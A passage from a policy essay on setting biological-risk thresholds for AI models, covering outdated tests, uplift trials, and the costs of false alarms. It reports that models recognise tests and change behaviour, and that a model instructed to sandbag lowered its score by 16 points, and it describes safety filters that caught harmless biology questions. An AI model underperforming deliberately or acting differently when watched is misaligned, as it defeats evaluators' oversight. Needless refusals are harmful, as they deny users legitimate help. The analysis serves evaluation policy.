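### When the tests go out of date

Developers released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. By the time the trial's result appeared, the AI models it used were more than six months old.

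*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) also casts doubt on the result. It reanalysed one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of them lacked practical skill. But many had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right combination with the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

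AI models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit, even if novices' laboratory skills have not improved. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on novices' lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard.

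Written tests become outdated even faster. METR says AI models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, and Anthropic plans to retire the DNA screening test because it doubts the scores reflect real biological success. The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for new biological weapons and automated research. IUCN, by contrast, does not expect to revise its criteria soon.

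But IUCN regularly updates the guidelines for applying those criteria. A regulator could likewise keep the limit for A, a doubling of novices' success, for many years and replace the tasks and benchmarks as they become outdated. Before retiring a test, evaluators would run the old and new versions on the same models so everyone could see how the scores compare. Each result would expire after a year.

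That answers most of the objection for A, though the comparison group will need attention. "The internet alone" was a clear condition in 2025, but Zhang and colleagues already had to keep participants away from AI answers in ordinary search results. For C, the objection stands. Once every new model beats 90 percent of experts on every available test, they will all meet C, and it will no longer be useful for distinguishing between them.

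### Low scores from a model that recognises a test

Unlike the species on the Red List, AI models can recognise that they are being tested, and this can change what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's automated audits of its models' behaviour. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits examine conduct, not skill in biology, so they don't show that any biology score is too low.

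A model can deliberately perform below its ability, but it can't fake a novice's success in a laboratory. The problem therefore casts much more doubt on a finding that a model is below the threshold than on a finding that it is over it.

Evaluators could allow for this by widening the range. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell by 16 percentage points. If M could underperform by as much, the upper bound for test 4 would rise from 57 to 73 percent, above the limit of 70, and the only benchmark on which M was clearly below the limit would become uncertain. With a margin that large, hardly any capable model could qualify as "below" on written tests, and most would stay undecided until the deadline, when they would count as "over". Evaluators could narrow the margin by training a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks, but they couldn't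 be sure that the copy was doing its best, so the objection still holds for findings of "below".

### What false alarms cost

The rule would put many models over the threshold, some of which would turn out to be harmless. How much that matters depends on the safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model with cautious filters that pass some requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the filters sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result meant, had been triggering these switches.

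For a model that stays on its developer's servers, a false alarm is a nuisance that the developer can reduce with practice, and it does much less harm than closing a fishery by mistake. METR makes a related argument that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because this gives developers time to make the safeguards more accurate.

Developers who publish their weights have no such remedy. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they hold, so "undecided" would mean no publication for up to six months, and "over" would mean no publication at all. A competitor may release several new models in that time. Biologists who want to run the model on their own computers, including those working on vaccines, would also lose access to it. The cost objection still applies to these models. A regulator could reasonably accept these losses to prevent a release that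 nobody can reverse, but would have to decide without a reliable estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.
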